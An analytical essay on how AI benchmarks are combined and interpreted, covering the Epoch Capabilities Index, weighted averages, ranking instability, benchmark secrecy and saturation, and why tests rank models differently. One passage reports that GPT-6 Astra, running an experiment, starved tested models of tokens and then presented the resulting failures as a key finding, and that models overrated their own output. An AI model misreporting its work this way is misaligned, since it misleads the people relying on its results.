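Outsiders can't fine-tune most leading models, but they can collect the models' published scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines such scores because a single benchmark covers a narrow range of skills, often saturates within a year or two, and can only compare models tested on it. A developer can also tune a model to a single benchmark, but this has less effect on a combined score. If tuning adds 10 points to a model's score on one of 20 benchmarks and nothing to the others, the model's average rises by only half a point.

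Combining benchmarks makes sense only if they have something in common. Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs across categories. The agreement is partly due to some benchmarks including models released years apart, since almost any test will rank GPT-2 below a model from 2025.

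### An S-shaped curve for every benchmark

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind (which funded the study), give each model one number, its capability. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty and a slope. The predicted score is

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same formula. It comes from item response theory, which test makers use to compare students who sat different exams.

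With a slope of 1, two models with capabilities of 2 and 3 would get these scores:

| | Benchmark of difficulty 2 | Benchmark of difficulty 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model with capability 2 | 50% | 5% |
| Model with capability 3 | 73% | 12% |

The same lead produces a 23-point gap on the first benchmark and a 7-point gap on the second. Both models would score over 99% on a benchmark of difficulty −3, so the formula also describes saturation.

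A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, ARC-AGI and WeirdML. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose capability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML can compare models over a wider range.

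### How overlapping models link old and new tests

Suppose an old model has been tested only on an easy benchmark, a new model only on a hard one, and a third model on both. Suppose also that both benchmarks have a slope of 1.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | not tested |
| Model in between | 88% | 12% |
| New model | not tested | 50% |

The intermediate model's 88% score on the easy benchmark puts it 2 units above that benchmark's difficulty, and its 12% score on the hard benchmark puts it 2 units below that one's. The hard benchmark is therefore 4 units harder. The old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark and the new model scores 50% on the hard one, so each model's capability equals its benchmark's difficulty, and the new model is 4 units more capable.

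In practice nobody knows the slopes in advance, and a mistake in the middle model's scores would distort the whole comparison. Software therefore estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the scores. Only differences on the resulting scale are meaningful, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A new result for one model can slightly change other models' numbers.

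According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index now combines 59 benchmarks and rates 264 models, each with at least four scores. Before fitting the curves, Epoch AI rescales scores so guessing counts as 0% and the best possible result as 100%. For example, 43% of the problems in the main part of FrontierMath's first version had errors, so the best possible score was 57%, and a raw score of 40% becomes about 70% (40/57).

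Epoch AI also takes each model's best score across settings such as reasoning effort. This is a reasonable way to measure a model's peak ability, but it favours models that evaluators have tested at more settings. The effect may be large, since Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort on Artificial Analysis's index.

### Disagreement counts as error

Epoch AI requires every slope to be positive, so if the index puts model A above model B, it predicts a higher score for A on all 59 benchmarks. If B wins on 15 of them, the index treats those results as noise. The noise level is fitted separately for each benchmark, and one that often disagrees with the rest will get a high noise level and less influence. But a benchmark may disagree because it has faulty questions or because it measures a different ability, and the fit can't distinguish between the two.

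Some of this "noise" has a clear pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for further dimensions. The first component accounted for about half the variance in scores. The second, which was only borderline significant, was high for models good at agent tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude.

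Ho and colleagues accept that one number can't fully describe a model, but they chose a single scale for simplicity. According to its *Overview*, Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics. These should be more useful to someone choosing a model for one kind of work.

### How well the curves fit

The original study used 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The curves explained 86% of the variance in scores, but part of that simply reflects differences in difficulty between benchmarks, which account for many low scores. Within a single benchmark, the curves explained an average of 71% of the variance for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% for those with more than 40. The typical error was about 10 percentage points, which is larger than the gaps between leading models on many benchmarks.

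Ho and colleagues tested the method by refitting the curves 100 times, each time dropping some of the benchmarks at random. The median estimate of progress among the best models was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the original 0.55, and 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64. They also tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which fit equally well.

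Capability also correlates with METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model usually fails at it. Capability accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. We should expect a strong correlation, since both measures rise with almost every new generation of models.

These tests support the long-run trend more than the ranking of the top models. The top ten models were within about 0.2 units of one another, which is a difference of at most 5 percentage points on a benchmark with a slope of 1.

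### Weighted averages

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is simpler. Every model takes the same nine tests, and the company averages the results using weights that it chooses. These are the weights in version 5, from October 2026:

| Category (25% each) | Tests and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
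| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

A weighted average doesn't assume that the tests measure the same ability. A model that is unusually good at coding gets credit for it, in proportion to coding's weight. The ranking therefore depends on the weights. Suppose model A scores 80 on a coding test and 40 on a science test, and model B scores 60 and 58:

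| Weights (coding, science) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 60 | 59 |
| 40%, 60% | 56 | 58.8 |

Neither set of weights is wrong. They suit people who want different things from a model.

The same could happen at the top of the real index, where Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57. Astra scores higher on both science tests, by 4 points on one and 11 on the other. If science made up half the index and the other categories shrank in proportion, Astra would probably lead by a point or two.

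A test's influence also depends on how widely its scores vary. If models score between 20% and 80% on one test and between 60% and 65% on another, the first will largely determine the ranking even if both have the same weight.

A weighted average can't easily track progress over several years, because its makers have to replace saturated tests, which makes scores from different versions incomparable. Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index for this purpose, and like the ECI, it uses item response theory.

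### Diverse tests and stable rankings

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare a collection of tests to an election in which the tests are the voters and the models are the candidates. Some collections, such as HELM, use only the order of the models on each test, and rank them by how often they beat one another. Suppose that A beats B on three tests and B beats A on two, so A ranks first. Then a third model, C, enters:

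| Tests | Order before C enters | Order after C enters |
|---|---|---|
| Three tests | A, B | A, B, C |
| Two tests | B, A | B, C, A |

A now wins 3 × 2 = 6 comparisons, and B wins 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7. B takes first place, although A and B have the same results against each other as before. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, any rule that uses only the voters' rankings must sometimes let an extra candidate affect the order of two others, unless it lets one voter decide everything or sometimes overrules a unanimous preference.

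Arrow's theorem doesn't cover averages of scores, because they depend on the size of each lead as well as the order of the models. Zhang and Hardt therefore measured how easily such averages change by considering what would happen if part of a test's answer key were random. If two models score 90% and 70% on yes-or-no questions, randomising half of the key brings them to about 70% and 60%. This keeps their order but halves the gap, as if the test had half its original weight in the average. Zhang and Hardt then searched for the mixture of such changes that would disturb the overall ranking most.

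The search could reverse the order of 11% of model pairs on GLUE, a collection of fairly similar language tasks, and 54% on the more varied Open LLM Leaderboard. The correlation between test diversity and ranking instability was 0.96 across seven collections that average scores. It was 0.61 across eleven collections that rank models by wins, where the search added extra models instead.

The 54% figure is a worst case, because the search could randomise nearly all of a test's answers, which amounts to removing the test. When the search had to leave at least half of every answer key intact, it could still reverse 13% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The 13% figure is a fairer measure of how much reasonable people might disagree about the weights.

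Diverse tests make it harder for a developer to tune to all of them, but they also make the ranking depend more on the weights. This trade-off weakens the case for combining tests. If the tests all agree, the ranking is stable, but a single test would have produced nearly the same one. Fitting curves instead of choosing weights by hand doesn't solve the problem. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two would in effect double its weight, even with the same questions.

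### Tuning that survives averaging

Averaging reduces errors that vary independently from test to test, but not errors that the tests share. Suppose tuning raises a model's scores on 25 benchmarks by an average of 5 points, and the increase varies independently between benchmarks with a standard deviation of 5 points. The model's average score will be about 5 points too high, with a standard error of only 5/√25 = 1 point. Practice at answering multiple-choice questions could cause a shared error like this, since it helps on many benchmarks at once.

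Ho and colleagues looked for tuning by comparing nine benchmarks whose scores leading developers had reported with ten whose scores none of them had reported. Models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to less than three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks produced a difference at least this large 22% of the time on average, so the result isn't statistically significant. The comparison could only detect tuning that favours the reported benchmarks, so it could miss training on a wide range of similar tasks, which might raise scores on both groups equally. Epoch AI accepts in its *FAQ* that tuning can lead the index to overestimate some models.

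Benchmarks also seem to share other influences. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed individual answers from over 4,000 models on six benchmarks. It found a strong general factor, but a structure that also gave each benchmark its own factor predicted the answers better. Even then, some questions from different benchmarks remained connected in ways that neither kind of factor explained. Shared tuning could cause this, but so could overlapping skills or quirks in how evaluators run the tests.

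When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by the general factor, adjusted for influences such as who had submitted them, only one model from the original leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. This suggests that a combined scale is much better at identifying a group of strong models than at picking the best one. It doesn't prove that the original leaders were overrated, because the adjusted ranking is itself an estimate.

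### The choice of tests

A single factor can also appear because the tests are too similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten well-known benchmarks. The paper takes this as evidence of a general capability, but also as a limitation of current tests, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

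Epoch AI's post on "Claudiness" offers two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it helps with everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them. Benchmark scores would rise together in either world. The difference matters to someone with an unusual job for a model, because in the contingent world a high score on the index is weak evidence that the model can do work no developer has trained for. An uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual could help settle which explanation is right, but outsiders don't know what would be unusual for a model whose training data they haven't seen.

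Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. But Ho and colleagues say their 38 benchmarks probably lean towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI also warns that a specialised model may score low despite excelling in its own field.

Changing the tests in an index can change the result a lot. In the previous version of the Artificial Analysis index, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. In version 5, the company puts the gap at 12 points, counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight although its weights weren't yet public. About 7 of the 12 points come from Terminal-Bench-Science, which is new to the index, and HLE-Diamond, which replaced the full HLE. These tests may be better than the old ones, and newer models may explain part of the change, but the company could reasonably have left both tests out.

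## Does secrecy keep a benchmark useful for longer?

Supporters of private test sets often claim both that secrecy stops memorisation from inflating scores and that it delays saturation, so the benchmark can distinguish the best models for longer. These claims need separate evidence. Memorisation wouldn't inflate scores on a secret test of grade-school arithmetic, but the test would still saturate as soon as the leading models could all do the sums.

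A leak can even make a benchmark look less saturated. If five models would each score 70% without leaked answers, but one has memorised a tenth of the answers, that model scores about 73% and appears to be the best. The spread of the top scores is therefore a poor guide to whether leaks have inflated them.

Still, inflated scores do reach the ceiling sooner. Suppose leaks add 8 points to scores on the public version of a test, and models honestly improve by 20 points a year. The public version then reaches any given score about five months before a private one would. The faster models improve, the less time secrecy buys. On SWE-Bench Pro the best score rose by 57 points in eight months, or about 7 points a month. At that speed, even 16 points of inflation would bring saturation forward by little more than two months. (Broken tasks and copied fixes probably account for part of the rise, so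 honest progress was slower and the delay would be longer.)

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which researchers wrote unpublished counterparts to a public question-answering benchmark that passed four statistical checks of similarity. Of the 20 models tested, the one with the largest gap scored 16 points higher on the public version, which is a lot. So secrecy could do a good deal to prevent inflated scores but rather little to keep a benchmark useful for longer.

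### How to measure saturation

The main evidence on lifespan is the study that Akhtar and colleagues presented at ICML 2026. They took the top five scores on each of 60 text-only benchmarks from public leaderboards and calculated

saturation index = exp(−R²)

where R is the gap between the first and fifth models, divided by the standard error of that gap. If the two models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. A gap of one standard error gives 0.37, and a gap of two gives 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "high" from 0.7 upwards, which corresponds to a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. By this standard 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated.

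Whether a benchmark was public or private made no detectable difference to how saturated it was, either in a direct comparison or in a regression that controlled for age, size and other properties. Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Benchmarks were more saturated if they were older and less saturated if they had more questions.

The standard error in this formula is much larger than the usual one, because Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions n with √n, the same adjustment that Nadgir and colleagues made for CORE-Bench. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, the best model scores 81% and the fifth-best scores 77%:

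| | With √500 ≈ 22 | With the full 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 12.2 points | 2.6 points |
| R | 0.33 | 1.55 |
| Saturation index | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The same scores count as high saturation in one column and low saturation in the other. Akhtar and colleagues chose √n because a few of their benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions and would hardly ever count as saturated with the full n. As a result, R does not measure the gap in ordinary standard errors.

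Computing the index with the full n doesn't work well with these labels either. On MATH-500, the top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index is 0.92. If n were all 500 questions, the index would be 0.14, or "low" saturation. Yet the first and fifth models differ by only five questions, or 1.4 ordinary standard errors, and few people would pick a model on that basis.

The figure of 29 out of 60 depends heavily on the formula. When Akhtar and colleagues used n instead of √n, only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same label. But the order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated changed little (rank correlation 0.92). The comparison of public and private benchmarks depends mostly on that order, so the choice of √n is not a strong reason to reject the comparison.

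Part of the finding about test size is built into the formula. Scores of 81% and 77% give an index of 0.90 with 500 questions and 0.62 with 10,000. This is reasonable, because more questions separate models better. It also means that keeping only part of a benchmark secret has a drawback, since, as *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out, a score that counts only the hidden questions is noisier. Hiding a fifth of the questions and ranking models on those alone makes the standard error √5 ≈ 2.2 times as large, so the ranking may stop being informative sooner.

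### What the effect of age could mean

Akhtar and colleagues suspect that older benchmarks are more saturated because developers have had longer to adapt to them, but they accept that their data can't establish the cause. Older benchmarks were also written for weaker models, and later models might have solved them without having seen anything similar. Hiding the questions could slow saturation if exposure is the main cause, but not if models are simply getting better.

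LiveBench's makers replace its questions, which should limit memorisation, but the top five models still scored within about a point of one another, and its index was 0.99. Because they scored only about 79%, this may be stagnation rather than saturation by the study's definition. The index can't distinguish between the two because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling.

### Only four of the benchmarks were private

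The main objection to the study's conclusion is that it compares 56 public benchmarks with four private ones. Suppose secrecy had worked perfectly and none of the four was highly saturated. Since 31 of the 60 benchmarks weren't, the probability of drawing four such benchmarks by luck is

(31 × 30 × 29 × 28)/(60 × 59 × 58 × 57) ≈ 6%

So even if secrecy had worked perfectly, the difference in a simple count would have missed the usual 5% significance threshold. Akhtar and colleagues compared the index values themselves, which is more sensitive, but an average of four values is still very uncertain. If the index varies between benchmarks with a standard deviation of 0.35, the private benchmarks would have to average about 0.35 lower for the difference to be significant. The study could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

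The way the researchers chose benchmarks may also have made secrecy look less effective. They took most of their candidates from developers' reports and kept only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports. Developers usually can't run private tests themselves, so most private tests would not qualify, and those that do are probably the ones developers know best. Labeling each benchmark as either public or private also groups tests that hide everything with tests that hide only the answers.

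The data from Akhtar and colleagues give no good reason to think that secrecy delays saturation, but they don't rule it out. Their conference slides therefore go too far when they list private test sets under "Myth Busting" and report "no protective effect" once developers know what kind of questions a test contains. Their paper recommends rotating hidden subsets as one way to keep a benchmark useful. *LLM Olympiad* (2026), which argues for a sealed exam, is more careful. It says that closed benchmarks can delay direct overfitting to the questions, but that developers may still over-optimise for the type of task.

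### Is expert writing the better protection?

The evidence is also weak for the claim in the study's abstract that expert curation makes benchmarks more resistant to saturation, because Akhtar and colleagues class this among the comparisons confounded by benchmark age. Multilingual benchmarks, for example, were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also younger (33 months on average, against 49), and age explained most of the difference.

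Three benchmarks written by experts show the same pattern. MATH-500, which the study dates to 2021, has an index of 0.92. GPQA Diamond, from 2023, has an index of about 0.88 if we apply the formula to its top scores and 198 questions. The study lists it with 564 questions, which would give 0.80. Humanity's Last Exam, from 2025, has an index of 0.22. Three cases are weak evidence, but expert writing didn't keep the older two from reaching a high index.

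A fairer comparison would match expert-written benchmarks with others of the same age on which models had similar initial scores. If the expert-written ones still lasted longer, difficulty and novelty would not explain the difference.

### The widening gap between leading and open-weight models

One could argue that the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index offers better evidence for secrecy. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% to 40% to make the index harder for developers to game. The share rose to 45% in version 4.3 and 60% in version 5, which came out in October. Between those last two versions, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. One possible explanation is that developers had tuned open-weight models to public tests and the private tests exposed this.

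The details don't support this. Artificial Analysis already had four private tests in version 4.3, and all of them kept their weights in version 5, though two were revised. The whole increase in the private tests' share, from 45% to 60%, comes from one new test, FrontierCode 2.0. Another 15% of the weight went to the public Terminal-Bench-Science. To make room, the company removed three public tests and halved the weight of a fourth. It lists HLE-Diamond as not private either.

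The published scores of the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, show where most of the gap comes from:

| Test | Private | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | No | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond | No | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | 15% | 46% | at most 28% | at least 2.7 |
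| CritPt v2 | Yes | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

The two public tests account for more than half of the gap, though they make up only a quarter of the index. If secrecy had exposed tuned models, the private tests should have contributed most. It seems more likely that the new tests require abilities in which open-weight models are further behind, or are hard enough to show differences that the old tests missed.

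An earlier revision shows how much changing the tasks can affect the gap between two models' scores. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 60 and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the same two models 55 and 43 on version 4.1. The gap doubled from 6 points to 12, and private tests made up only 20% of that version.

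New models also change the gap. When version 4.3 came out, the leaders scored 53, and none of the six highest scores listed, the lowest of which was 47, belonged to an open-weight model. The gap was therefore probably at least 6 points, and a later release must have cut it to 3. The gap also depends on which models count as open-weight. Among models whose weights were already public in October, which excludes Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best score was 32. Artificial Analysis puts that 26 points behind the leader.

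It isn't clear that developers of open-weight models tune to public tasks more than other developers do. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of how well models use software tools, has 500 public tasks and 500 private ones. On average, open-weight models scored 3.8 points higher on the public tasks than on the private ones, a smaller gap than for Anthropic's models (4.8), Google's (5.2) or OpenAI's (8.4). *MCP-Atlas* warns against treating these gaps as evidence of contamination, because it compares few models and the public tasks may be easier.

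Even if secrecy had widened the gap in the index, that would be evidence about whether the scores are honest, not about how long the benchmark stays useful. Version 5 is too recent for anyone to know how long its private tests will keep separating the best models.

### An experiment that would settle it

To isolate the effect of secrecy, researchers would need public and private tasks that differ in nothing else. They could get them like this:

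1. Write and audit one large pool of tasks, then split it at random into two halves, balanced by subject and difficulty.
2. Test existing models on both halves before publishing anything, to find out how much harder one half is by chance.
3. Publish one half with its answers and keep the other secret.
4. Test every important new model on both halves for several years, with the same scaffold and settings.
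5. Track how far scores on the public half pull ahead, and when each half stops separating the top five models.

The baseline in step 2 is essential. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, has 30 public questions and 112 private ones, and 28 models scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the public questions. A model that later scored the same on both sets would have gained 3.8 points on the public questions relative to that baseline, a possible sign of contamination that comparing its two scores alone would miss.

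Suppose that in the proposed experiment, existing models average 50% on the half that will become public and 52% on the half that will stay private. Two years later, a new model scores 80% on the public half and 75% on the private half. Its public score is 5 points higher, but existing models scored 2 points lower on that half before its release, so the estimated inflation is 7 points. With 1,000 tasks in each half, the gap for one model has a standard error of about 2 points, so the researchers could detect inflation of 7 points but might miss inflation of 2 or 3.

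If models scored 7 points higher on the public half but both halves stopped separating the top models in the same month, secrecy would have prevented inflated scores without making the benchmark useful for longer. If the private half kept separating the top models for another year, secrecy would have done both. Each pool gives only one date per half, so the researchers would need several pools, ideally covering knowledge, coding and research tasks.

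Some benchmarks already have part of this design. *GIM* (2026), which combines several kinds of reasoning in each task, compared 47 model configurations on its public and private parts. The two sets of ability estimates correlated at about 0.97, and no configuration stood out as inflated on the public part. This would be a good baseline, but measuring the effect of publication requires testing later models. *NitiBench+* (2026), a Thai legal benchmark, has a public part, a hidden part and a reserve of 672 questions that will replace the hidden part if it leaks. A reserve would be valuable in an experiment lasting years, because evaluators may have to send the private questions to developers' servers many times.

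*NitiBench+* treats a much higher score on the public part as proof that a model has seen those questions. A random split makes this inference safer, because practice on similar tasks should help equally on both halves. For the same reason, the split can't measure the full effect of secrecy. Developers can see from the published half exactly what kind of task is in the hidden half, and train for it. A completely secret benchmark might stay useful for longer because developers wouldn't know what to train for. To test that, researchers would have to create several whole benchmarks and choose at random which to publish.

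## Why do benchmarks rank the same models differently?

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis gave the leading models nine tests, and six different models came first on at least one of them:

| Test | What the model has to do | Leader | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Write code that a maintainer would merge | Claude Opus 5.5 | 46% |
| HLE-Diamond | Answer expert-level academic questions | Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% |
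| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recall facts and admit ignorance | Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 (index) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Do research tasks through a command line | GPT-6 Astra | 63% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | GPT-6 Astra | 72% |
| AA-Briefcase | Produce spreadsheets, slides and memos for business projects | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,812 (rating) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Finish complex technical jobs through a command line | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 67% |
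| AutomationBench-AA | Automate workflows in simulated business software | Gemini 4 Argon | 78% |
| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | Muse Wonder Full | 33% |

The two coding tests disagree most sharply. On FrontierCode 2.0, Opus scored 46% and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored at most 28%. But Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* had Kimi in first place by late November with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. Opus was outside the top three, so it scored at most about 64%.

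Indexes that combine many tests also rank models differently. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 50 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind GPT-6 Astra at 57. On the index in Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, dated 6 October, Argon ranks first of 41 models with 68.9%, ahead of Astra at 63.1%.

Newer models have changed the order at the top, but benchmarks still disagree. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads the Artificial Analysis index with 65, according to O’Shei's *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (2026). *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra second with about 62. But Astra leads Fable by 19.3% to 16.4% on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026).

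### A tie on the index and a wide gap at work

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level at the top of Epoch AI's index, the ECI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested them and four other models on tasks that Epoch AI's employees do, with people grading the results. Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%.

The percentages show how much of a rubric each model met, where the rubric lists what Epoch AI would expect from an employee. Epoch AI would hand a task over only to a model that scored 100% on it, and none of the six did so on any task. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a reason to be wary of benchmarks that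 use a model as the judge.

Hand grading can catch mistakes like those in an earlier round, which *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader that only checked whether the code ran and produced a results table would probably have passed this work. When Claude Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in Epoch AI's style, it crammed too much information into the chart.

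In that round, published in October, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 65%. The next Claude model scored 17 points higher, while the next Astra model did not improve, although it scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. This comparison is reliable only to the extent that the two rounds are similar, and Epoch AI changes its tasks. It had already dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

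The October tasks fell into five categories. If the November tasks did too, and the difference between the two models varied across categories with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average difference would have a standard error of 20/√5 ≈ 9 points. The 17-point gap would then be 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The scores also depend on one organisation's idea of good work.

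Other benchmarks judged by people don't all favour Claude. In July the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 did 15.8% of a set of freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional, against 6.3% for GPT-5.5. But GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by 1,318 to 1,271 on AA-3D, where people compare interactive 3D scenes without knowing which model built them. On the usual rating scale, that lead means Astra wins about 57% of the votes between the two.

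### What each explanation predicts

Five explanations could account for disagreements like these, and they make different predictions:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Chance error | The order changes on another batch of similar tasks |
| Unequal preparation | A lead shrinks on fresh tasks, or once every model has had the same practice |
| Scaffold and effort settings | The order changes in another scaffold or with another budget |
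| Faulty grading | The gap comes from particular tasks and disappears when someone corrects the grader |
| Different abilities | The same model keeps winning on new tests of the same kind, even after equal practice |

More than one of the five explanations can apply to the same pair of scores. Opus and Kimi swap places between FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench, so they are a useful case to check against each.

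### How much chance can explain

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks. For scores around 65%, the difference between two models has a standard error of up to 8 points, or about 6 if their results have a correlation of 0.5. If Opus is just below GPT-6.2 Astra's 64.1%, Kimi's lead over Opus is about 3 points, which could easily be luck. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, but that doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having so few tasks.

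Kimi trailed Opus on FrontierCode by at least 18 points, with a standard error of no more than 6. That gap is too large to be due to chance, although chance could explain Kimi's lead over Opus on the other test.

Deciding whether the two tests really disagree requires comparing the gaps between models on each test. Opus goes from at least 18 points ahead on one to at least 3 behind on the other, a swing of at least 21 points. The standard error of that swing is at most √(6² + 8²) = 10 points, so the swing just passes the usual threshold of about two standard errors.

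Passing the significance test is weaker evidence here because this pair was chosen for its striking disagreement. Ten models make 45 pairs and nine tests make 36 pairs, so there are 45 × 36 = 1,620 possible disagreements of this kind. Even if every model had the same relative strength on every test, about 5% of them, or 81, would look significant by chance. A disagreement chosen this way therefore needs stronger evidence than one predicted in advance.

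Chance could also produce six different leaders across nine tests. If ten models were equally good and each test's winner were random, nine tests would have on average 10 × (1 − 0.9⁹) ≈ 6 different winners. The number of leaders is therefore weak evidence that the tests rank models differently for reasons other than chance, although some individual leads are too large to be luck.

Saturated tests are even less reliable at separating the top models. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard*, which covers an older version with 89 tasks, puts Opus 5.5 first with 87.64% and GPT-6 Astra second with 87.27%. Those scores match 234 and 233 successes in 267 attempts, so the two models probably differ by a single success. Astra's 2.9-point lead over Fable 5.2 on GDPx could also be due to chance, since its standard error is roughly 3 to 4 points.

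### Practice on similar tasks

Kimi does well on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is public, and badly on FrontierCode 2.0, which is private. We would expect this pattern if Moonshot AI had prepared Kimi for Terminal-Bench in particular. Terminal-Bench's makers say that they do everything in the open, including checking and repairing each task. This makes the benchmark easier to audit, but it also shows developers exactly what to practise. Lambert (2026) remarks in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than anyone has for designing meaningful tests.

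Terminal-Bench-Science is evidence against this explanation. It is also public and uses the same kind of command line, so general practice at command-line work should have helped on both benchmarks. Yet Kimi scored 34% on it and Opus scored 59%. Developers may have had less time to prepare for Terminal-Bench-Science, which is only at version 0.1, or Kimi may know less science, but the results from these two benchmarks aren't enough to tell which. New tasks in the style of Terminal-Bench 4.0 would be more informative, because a lead that came from practising on the published tasks should shrink on them.

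Preparation could also explain the tie between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's index. If OpenAI trained Astra harder on problems that software can grade, Astra would score higher on most benchmarks than its work for Epoch AI would suggest. Averaging the scores into an index wouldn't remove this error, because most of the tests would share it.

### Scaffolds and effort settings

A change of scaffold can reverse an order, as it did on CORE-Bench. Terminal-Bench's leaderboard for version 2.1 has a clear example:

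| Model | Terminus 2 (the benchmark's own scaffold) | The developer's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 66.3% (Gemini CLI) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.1% | 69.7% (Claude Code) |

Gemini leads by 8 points in one column and trails by 3 in the other. Each score has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, and the swing between the columns is more than twice the margin of error for that swing.

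Kimi models may be especially sensitive to the choice of scaffold. Wizwand's tracker page *Command-line Interface Tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0* lists an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, at 49.4% in Terminus 2, 27.5% in Qwen Code and 9% in Claude Code. MiniMax M2.1, another Chinese model, scored higher in Claude Code (42.7%) than in Terminus 2 (32.6%). Kimi K3 did poorly on FrontierCode both in Artificial Analysis's scaffold, Stirrup, and in Cognition's own set-up, where it scored 17.7% on FrontierCode 2.0. If scaffolds explain these low scores, both must have disadvantaged Kimi in the same way.

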